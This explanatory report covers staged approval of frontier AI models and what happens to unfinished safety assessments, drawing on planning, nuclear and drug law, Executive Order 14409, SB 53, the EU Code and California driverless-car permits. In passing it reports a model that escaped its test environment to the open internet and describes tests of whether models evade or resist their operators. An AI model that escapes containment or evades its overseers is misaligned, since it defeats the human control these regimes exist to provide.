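# Completing or reopening unfinished safety assessments at later stages of AI deployment approval

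## What is a staged approval, and how does an assessment end up unfinished?

A staged approval is permission that an authority gives through two or more successive decisions, each letting the applicant go further. Each decision point is called a gate. In England, a builder can obtain a decision on the principle of a housing estate before anyone has designed the houses. In the United States, a drug company tests a compound on volunteers and then on patients, and may sell it only after the regulator has reviewed the results. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers six stages in the life of a nuclear plant, from the choice of site to decommissioning. AI developers also set their own gates when they decide internally whether to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest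 level of capability of its time.

A gate decision about risk should be based on a safety assessment, meaning the tests and analysis that show what could go wrong and how likely it is. An assessment is incomplete when it lacks a part that the decision needed. In a staged approval, the obvious remedy is to do the missing work at the next gate. It is less clear whether the authority may require this, because by then the applicant holds a permission and has probably spent money because of it. Most of the law on that question comes from land-use planning, environmental protection, nuclear licensing and medicines regulation.

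### Why authorities approve in stages

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *Outline planning applications parameter plans marked as illustrative* (2022) that outline planning permission lets a developer confirm that a form of development is acceptable in principle and leave the details for later approval. Under the government's guidance, *Making an application* (2014), an outline permission settles the general principles of how a site can be developed and carries conditions that require the later approvals. Planners call the remaining details reserved matters, and according to the Planning Portal, a website for planning applicants, the developer may lawfully start work only once the authority has approved them. Applicants want early certainty about the principle so that they can pay for detailed drawings without fearing that the authority will then reject the whole idea.

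The IAEA recommends that nuclear regulators consider giving early feedback on sites and design features, especially for first-of-a-kind designs. This feedback does not authorise anything, but the regulator should document it and refer to it in later licensing.

The other reason for stages is that some evidence does not exist at the start. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the sequence for medicines, in which Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in people who have it. Nobody can run the later trials responsibly without the results of the earlier ones. The problem is greater with AI, because a model starts out as random numbers and has no capabilities to test until it is trained, so before training a developer can offer only forecasts.

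These two reasons conflict. An early decision is useful only if the authority will stand by it, but the authority must also be free to act on late evidence, or there is no point in collecting it.

### A two-gate proposal for frontier AI

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives the most detailed design for a staged approval of frontier models. It adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The design is a proposal with a hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration, and is separate from what the United States has adopted for frontier models, including Executive Order 14409. The process would cover only models that a developer plans to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), a threshold no model was known to have crossed when Salvador wrote. It has five phases separated by gates,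 and the two most important permissions are those required before large-scale training and before deployment.

To get the first approval, the Training Authorization, the developer describes the model and its intended use, gives a training timetable, and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at set points during training, with a tolerance range around each forecast. The regulator checks the forecasts most closely, and would probably refuse an application if it could not verify that they were reasonable.

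During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against those forecasts. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it must revise what it expects from the rest of the run, and a large upward revision should bring tighter safety and security measures. The regulator may halt training if the revised forecast would probably not have earned an authorisation at the start. To save time, Salvador has the regulator write the deployment requirements during training, while the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer therefore commits to a training run, which in 2024 could cost more than a hundred million dollars, before anyone has settled which requirements the finished model must meet.

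At the second gate, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of them. If the regulator cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or arguments. It can also conclude that the model fails as it stands. The developer may then ask to change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or to narrow the setting in which it will deploy the model. Approval is a model deployment card, which lists the permitted uses and makes every other deployment illegal.

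Other proposals set the approval stages differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers at first only notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As models grow more dangerous, developers could also have to submit a risk assessment beforehand, and in time perhaps get the regulator's approval. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considers separate licences for the data centre, training and deployment. He also considers a single licence for deployment, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely and securely. This would let the regulator judge earlier work at a later stage. A regulator can order tests of a finished model at any time, but it cannot undo the theft of a model from a data centre. Smith gives the risk of theft as a reason to regulate before deployment.

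### Five ways an assessment stays incomplete

Sometimes an assessment is unfinished because nobody thought of a test. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Salvador recounts that no one tested the liquid for toxicity until patients had died. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The company had approved the drug itself, because federal law did not yet require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale.

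An authority can also openly decide at one gate to leave part of the assessment to a later one, which is called a deferral. Reserved matters in English planning are a standard example. Because a deferral is on the record, the applicant knows from the start that more work is coming and can budget for it.

A third gap occurs when the work is not yet possible. There is no model to examine before training, and there may still be no reliable method for examining it afterwards. Smith described the evaluation of AI systems in early 2024 as a science in its infancy. Salvador would let the regulator set a requirement for which no test exists, provided that one soon will. An authority that recognises that the work is not yet possible will usually defer it to a later gate. That choice is harder when nobody can tell when a method will be available, because the later gate may come before the method does.

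Deadlines also cut assessments short. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962. Some laws grant approval automatically when an authority misses its deadline, however little of the assessment it has finished. This is called a deemed approval. Commercial deadlines can also cut short the assessment at a developer's internal gate. Salvador cites a *Washington Post* report from July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

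Finally, new knowledge can make an assessment outdated even if it was complete on the day of the decision. Salvador gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. The technique raised the performance of every sufficiently capable model at once, including models whose developers had already finished testing them. Wide release adds to the problem because millions of users try things that no test team thought of.

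Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation, in which a regulator demands tests and uses the results to permit or forbid the next step, suits frontier AI as well as it suits medicines. A drug's molecule stays the same after it is assessed, but further training can change an AI model's behaviour, and so can the software that another company builds around it. This makes it hard to define what the regulator has approved or when a changed model counts as a new one. The harms are also harder to assess. Regulators have decades of statistics on liver damage from drugs, whereas nobody may be able to estimate the probabilities of the known harms from AI, and some harms may not have been identified at all. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also worry that regulators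 will not see all of a developer's testing and that some developers will evade the rules. They conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but that better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them.

Salvador favours approval regulation but concedes much of this, and rates writing a complete list of deployment requirements among the deepest obstacles to the scheme. If no one can list every harm, no assessment of a frontier model is complete in an absolute sense, so "incomplete" has to mean short of what the particular decision needed. A different difficulty is that the model may change between gates. Regulators in several fields use the term "substantial modification" for a change to an approved system that is large enough to require a new assessment. If a frontier model changes that much between gates, the authority is assessing a new system and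 has no old assessment to complete.

The stress tests also show that the five kinds of gap overlap. The missing house-price scenario could count as an oversight or as a gap that later events revealed, depending on what the supervisors should have foreseen. The label matters because an authority that forgot a test has less justification for burdening the applicant again than one that has learned something new.

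### Finishing, reopening and attaching a condition

An authority that notices a gap can finish the open point at the next gate, reopen (re-examine) a point that an earlier gate decided, or attach a condition that the approval holder must meet before or after going ahead. Salvador's scheme includes all three. The regulator finishes an open point when it asks for more experiments before deployment, and reopens one when it halts a training run because the forecasts behind the authorisation have turned out wrong. The deployment card is a set of conditions.

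In practice, the same request can finish an assessment, reopen it, or set a condition on approval. Suppose a regulator asks for a new test of whether a model can write malicious software. The test finishes the assessment if that question was deferred at the earlier gate, and reopens it if the risk was found acceptable there. The regulator could also grant the approval and make the test a condition of keeping it.

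Most legal disputes over unfinished assessments are about this difference, because the parties often agree that the work would be useful but disagree about whether an earlier decision has already settled the matter. The principle behind the disagreement is finality, the rule that a decided point stays decided unless a stated exception applies. Milton Keynes City Council's *Outline applications*, guidance for developers in one English city, applies it strictly. An application for approval of reserved matters cannot vary a detail that the council considered in full at the outline stage, or reopen the principle of the development or issues such as its effect on existing infrastructure. Under this guidance, a council that realises only at this point that the local roads will not cope is too late to raise the problem. Yet the same guidance allows the council to consider a reserved matter in part,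 so a single topic can be partly decided and partly open, and someone has to work out which parts are settled.

Nuclear regulators routinely make requests for further evidence that would come too late in the planning process. The IAEA accepts that a regulator may ask for additional safety demonstrations after issuing a licence, and it expects periodic safety reviews that can end in suspension of the licence. A plausible reason for the difference is that a reactor can become more dangerous after completion, which a housing estate seldom does.

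Conditions make the choice less stark but do not remove it. The IAEA defines licence conditions as legally binding requirements, specific to one licence, that supplement the general rules or make them more precise. An ordinary condition can oblige the holder to finish a test by a certain date, but it does not necessarily let the authority withdraw or rewrite the approval if the result is bad. For that, the authority may need a reopener clause, a condition that reserves its right to change the approval later on stated grounds. An applicant who accepts such a clause gives up some certainty, but knows this at the outset.

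An overlooked point fits badly into this scheme because nobody decided it or openly left it for later. The same problem has arisen in European environmental law with multi-stage consents, which are permissions made up of a principal decision and later implementing decisions. The European Court of Justice has ruled on when an assessment missing from the principal decision must be carried out at a later one.

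### An invented example

In this invented case, a developer wants to build a frontier model in a country whose law requires three approvals. The first allows training. The second allows limited release to a small group of chosen users, in this case 100 organisations. The third allows general release to the public.

At the first gate, the regulator considered the forecast of the model's ability to break into computer systems, judged the planned safeguards sufficient and recorded that finding, which completed the cyber assessment. The authorisation explicitly deferred tests for loss of control, meaning tests of whether the model would evade or resist the people running it, until there was a trained model to test. Neither the application nor the authorisation mentioned whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the regulator did not ask.

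When training ends, the developer applies for limited release. The regulator now asks for the loss-of-control results, and the developer has little basis for objecting because it has known since the first gate that they would be due. The regulator also wants to repeat the cyber assessment, because a new prompting technique has made similar models better at finding software flaws than anyone forecast. This time the developer can point to a recorded finding and ask what entitles the regulator to reopen it.

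The developer and the regulator are likely to end up in court over the biological assessment. The developer would argue that the regulator had every chance to ask about biology, and that by authorising the model as a whole it accepted whatever risk the application presented. The regulator would reply that it cannot have decided a question it never considered. The regulator could try to avoid this dispute by approving access for the 100 organisations on condition that the developer completes the biological tests before general release. In the meantime, those organisations would be using a model whose biological risks nobody had measured.

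## What do the rules for frontier AI models say about unfinished assessments?

Neither US federal law nor European Union law requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, so the three approvals in the invented example have no exact counterpart in either place. The US government invites developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. California and the EU require developers to assess and report on risks, and the developers have written their own policies on when to hold a model back. All of these create checkpoints of some kind, but in most cases the developer decides whether its own model is ready to proceed.

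### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and at first gave only about 50 organisations access. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Mythos and a similar OpenAI system changed the Trump administration's approach to AI policy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after months of internal debate.

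Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access to help them strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

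Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, and the developer then decides when to begin the limited release. The order includes no decision point for general release.

The order does not require any assessment to be finished before the limited release. It does not make release depend on the result of the government's tests, and it has no provision for a test that is still running on the thirtieth day. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order therefore does not stop a developer from going ahead when the tests are incomplete or the result is bad.

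The review could easily be too short. Mondaq reports that earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days of access, and describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that the review may not last long enough to identify the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow. The order limits those criteria to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even if no one had tested its biological knowledge.

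Outsiders would also struggle to notice a missing test. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but Liu considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense.

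The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. An official said only that the administration would discuss it with industry partners, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. It may contain a rule for unfinished tests, such as an extension of the 30 days, but a developer's competitors, customers and critics cannot check.

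### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government first asked a developer to limit a model's release before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to everyone when it introduced the models on 26 June 2026, but it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The national security concerns behind the request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

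By then the model had passed OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the most capable of the three, did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* describes tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers in which Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also run automated searches for ways around the model's safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It said it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmark results could not account for every way people might use it or combine it with other tools.

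During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Stan (2026) reported on 8 July, in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, that the department had approved a wide release. Until then, about 20 partners had access, and officials had approved each by name. OpenAI announced that the public launch would follow on 9 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*.

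This is the closest the United States has come to a staged approval of a frontier model, and it went beyond the order. Under section 3, the government examines a model before the trusted partners receive it, but here the partners were using GPT-5.6 while CAISI was still testing it. The clearance also covered general release, which the order leaves to the developer. In effect, officials used the limited release as time to finish an assessment they considered incomplete. That approach has the same drawback as the conditional approval in the invented example.

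The additional testing ended within 12 days of the preview's launch. Without a published standard for passing, outsiders cannot tell whether the government completed the assessment or simply stopped. OpenAI cooperated, but wrote in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

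### The dispute over de facto licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the government now runs a licensing system without a statute. He says the administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may have a model. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Two weeks before OpenAI formally agreed to the government's request, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Conner reads those controls as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse a request.

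Conner objects mainly to unchecked presidential control. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. But he argues that a secret process would let a president make hidden demands about what a model may say, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He wants Congress to write the process into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to override a restriction.

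In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, opposes any requirement that AI models be approved before release. He wrote before the order, after a White House adviser had suggested that developers might have to prove advanced systems safe before releasing them, as drug companies do. Castro replies that AI models are information products, closer to software or speech than to drugs, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than requiring permission first. Developers often build a new model within months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. He also expects little gain in safety, since foreign developers would keep releasing similar models, some of them free to download. He would spend more on CAISI's voluntary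 testing and on fixing the insecure software that makes AI-assisted attacks possible.

The GPT-5.6 case gives each of them some support. The delay lasted under two weeks, far less than the years Castro feared, though we can't tell from one release how long the next will take. His warning that requiring permission makes technical decisions political looks stronger, because officials approved individual customers without published criteria. It is hard to judge whether the extra tests made GPT-5.6 any safer, because OpenAI and the government settled the matter in private.

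Without a statute, officials cannot use the order to compel a developer to complete an unfinished test. The order also expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A developer that has cooperated therefore cannot hold officials to their clearance, and lacks the finality that an English builder gets from an outline permission. The public likewise has no legal means under the order to demand the missing work.

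### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks.

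The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Salvador's proposal. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving outsiders a model to use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a limited release to paying customers requires a report.

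These large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous. They must "write, implement, comply with" the framework as well as publish it, according to the provision quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. The provision turns voluntary commitments into legal duties, although developers still choose what to commit to.

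No state official has to approve the report or the model before release. The law also does not list the tests a developer must run, so a missing test is a violation only if the developer's framework required it or the developer makes a materially misleading statement about the risk or its own compliance. The state can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An incomplete assessment is therefore unusually easy to define, as one that falls short of what the developer promised. Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, because fewer omissions would then count as violations.

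The Midas Project, a watchdog group, raised this problem within weeks. In a February 2026 complaint, it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having "High" cyber capability. According to the complaint, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the company released the model without them.

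OpenAI denied any violation. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. The company had no definitive test for the second ability and relied on indirect evidence that the model lacked it. The complaint therefore depended partly on an assessment that nobody yet knew how to complete, and on whether a developer may resolve the doubt in its own favour. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a watchdog's complaint cannot by itself make a developer finish an assessment.

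### The European Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed rules on when a developer must do each part of an assessment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly the risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

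Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, assessment begins during development. The developer chooses trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or an expansion of access to users. At each point, it runs lighter evaluations, which may be automated. If the results are worrying, it should widen the assessment or carry out a full one. These trigger points resemble the forecast checks in Salvador's proposal, except that no regulator has to authorise the training.

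The developer must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It decides by comparing the model with risk tiers it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so work done at each trigger point can contribute to the final assessment.

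The developer still decides whether to release a model, but the Code restricts that decision more tightly than American rules do. A signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market. The Code also covers further development, so a bad result at a trigger point can delay training long before release.

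By the time of release, the developer must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, sets out the assessment and justifies the decision to go ahead. The Code expressly allows the developer to submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

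This exception extends the deadline for the documentation but not for the assessment. A developer that has not tested its model for biological risks cannot use the 15 days to release the model first and test it afterwards. But the AI Office could have trouble telling an unwritten report from an unfinished assessment until the full report arrives, and by then the model might have been on the market for three weeks.

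### The developers' own gates

SB 53 and the Code both depend heavily on what developers have promised in their own policies. In December 2025, METR found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Generally, a company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests its models against it and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

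The largest developers apply their safety conditions at slightly different points. In the version of its policy that METR examined, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" capability also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. Anthropic's policy set required safeguards for each capability threshold, covering both deployment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

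A threshold takes effect when someone finds that a model has reached it, so a test that was never run, or that gave an unclear result, may leave the model under looser rules by default. Seven of the twelve policies include commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which reduces the risk of underestimating them. A company can also choose stricter protections when it is in doubt, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections after evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

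The same release showed how a developer can change what counts as finished. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show the next level approaching. These were missing from the policy when Claude Opus 4 came out, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Part of the preparation promised in 2023 was therefore missing, but the policy in force no longer required it. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for revisions.

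The label a company gives a release can also affect when it publishes safety documentation. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version, and about three weeks later it published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Critics accused the company of breaking its public commitments on transparency. Google said the model was still experimental and that documentation would follow. A similar release today would be harder to defend under SB 53, because the reporting duty depends on whether outsiders can use the model, with no exception for models labeled "experimental".

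Companies' own safety checks do sometimes stop a model. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company concluded that the model did not meet its safety requirements and decided not to release it, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Around the same time, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models because one had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not need an outside authority's agreement to do so.

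On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four parts: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The committee must make sure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. This could alert people who did not build the model to unfinished work, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith.

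Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 covered three separate stages, which were training, general release and internal use. The company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links the six weeks to a model's release, but Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, report a delay to training. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

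The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident caused the training delay. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training began. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it has set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. A delay before training, unlike one before release, also addresses the risk of theft that Smith raised. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

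Anthropic chose the standard and the deadline, and it will judge whether it has met them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company could extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. He also argues for legislation that would take part of this judgement away from developers. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable.

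## What do approvals for driverless cars, medical AI and other AI products say?

Public authorities already have the kind of power over some AI products that Amodei wants them to have over frontier models. Companies need officials' permission to run driverless cars in California or let software prescribe medicine in Utah, and both states grant it in steps. The European Union, Canada and the US government also have rules on how much of an assessment must be finished before a risky system goes into use.

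### Driverless cars in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means any use on public roads outside a testing programme. It adopted new rules for all three permits on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also allow autonomous vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds in the state for the first time.

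In California, a manufacturer must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that imitate the places where it wants to drive before it tests them on public roads. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can then get a permit to test with a trained driver in the seat, and after 50,000 miles in autonomous mode, it can apply to test without a driver. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before the manufacturer can apply to deploy driverless cars. For heavy trucks, both requirements are 500,000 miles, and up to 400,000 miles of each may be driven in other states if the manufacturer supplies the same reports that California requires.

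The miles must cover the whole "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to work. So a company that has tested only on dry suburban streets can't use those miles to get a permit for freeways in fog. But Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a minimum of 100,000 test miles can expose frequent faults but would reveal almost nothing about fatal ones.

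The rest of the evidence comes from a safety case, a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer describes its safety case in each permit application. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with the federal approach, under which safety self-assessments are voluntary and the federal regulator does not approve or comment on them. California requires a safety case, and the DMV will examine its substance, with outside experts if necessary.

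Four of the safety case's 14 core elements become due only when the manufacturer wants to test without a driver: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and firefighters, and protection against misuse by passengers. The regulator has written this deferral into its general rules, and a human driver can take over until the work is due.

An earlier draft of the California DMV's rules required a "completed" safety case. The DMV removed the word, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers must keep refining a safety case throughout the life of the system. The DMV also decided that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the argument, because the full evidence may be voluminous and highly technical. Removing "completed" makes sense for software that its maker keeps improving, but it leaves the regulator without a document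 that anyone has declared finished. The DMV could also miss a gap in the full evidence, which it sees only if it asks.

The rules are firmer about gaps that the DMV does notice. If an application for a testing permit is deficient, the manufacturer gets a reasonable time to correct it, and the DMV must refuse the permit if the deficiency remains. For deployment, the DMV has 30 business days to notify the manufacturer that its application is incomplete. The manufacturer can supply the missing material until one year after the original submission, when an unapproved application expires. Meanwhile, the vehicles stay at the earlier stage. The rules do not provide for deploying first and supplying a missing part of the application later.

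The DMV largely decides how much evidence is enough. It must approve a deployment application if the manufacturer has submitted everything required and has done the testing "necessary to satisfy the department" that the risk is not unreasonable. Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV may also ask for any other information it considers necessary to assess safety, and the rules do not limit these requests to questions that an earlier permit left open. In the invented frontier-model case, a regulator with these powers could ask for the overlooked biological tests at the second gate and withhold the permit until the results satisfied it.

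A testing permit gives a manufacturer no assurance that it will be allowed to deploy, so the manufacturer has less reason to complain than an English builder would. A deployment permit does provide some certainty. Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up, so nobody has to repeat the assessment for a renewal.

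Further gates appear only when the manufacturer wants to make one of seven listed changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase in maximum speed of more than 15 miles per hour
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each listed change requires an updated safety case and additional test miles (25,000 for an ordinary car and 250,000 for a heavy truck), and the manufacturer may not deploy the change until the DMV approves it. The list does not include new versions of the driving software, although one could alter the vehicle's behaviour more than a change of operating hours would. Other regulators would ask whether such an update is a substantial modification.

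The California DMV had also proposed that manufacturers send a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core elements. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the requirement burdensome. The DMV now expects a description with each application or when it asks for one. Between applications, it relies on regular reports of collisions, system failures and vehicles stuck in traffic, and it can restrict or suspend a permit, as it has with Cruise and Waymo. One restriction is to require a test driver in the vehicle again, which in effect returns the manufacturer to the first stage.

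A robotaxi company in California needs permission from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The DMV prohibits fares during testing and says its permits do not replace any other licence. Covington notes that the 2026 rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged. In a 2020 decision, the Commission required companies that want to charge for driverless rides to submit a passenger safety plan. It can therefore examine questions that a permit to drive does not cover, such as what happens to a passenger when the car stops in a dangerous place. However, each authority may assume the other has examined a risk.

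### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah uses temporary agreements with individual companies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. The office makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change, so treating real patients is part of the assessment.

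The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made its first prescribing agreement with Doctronic. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written, mostly for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second phase, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and reviewers examine a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

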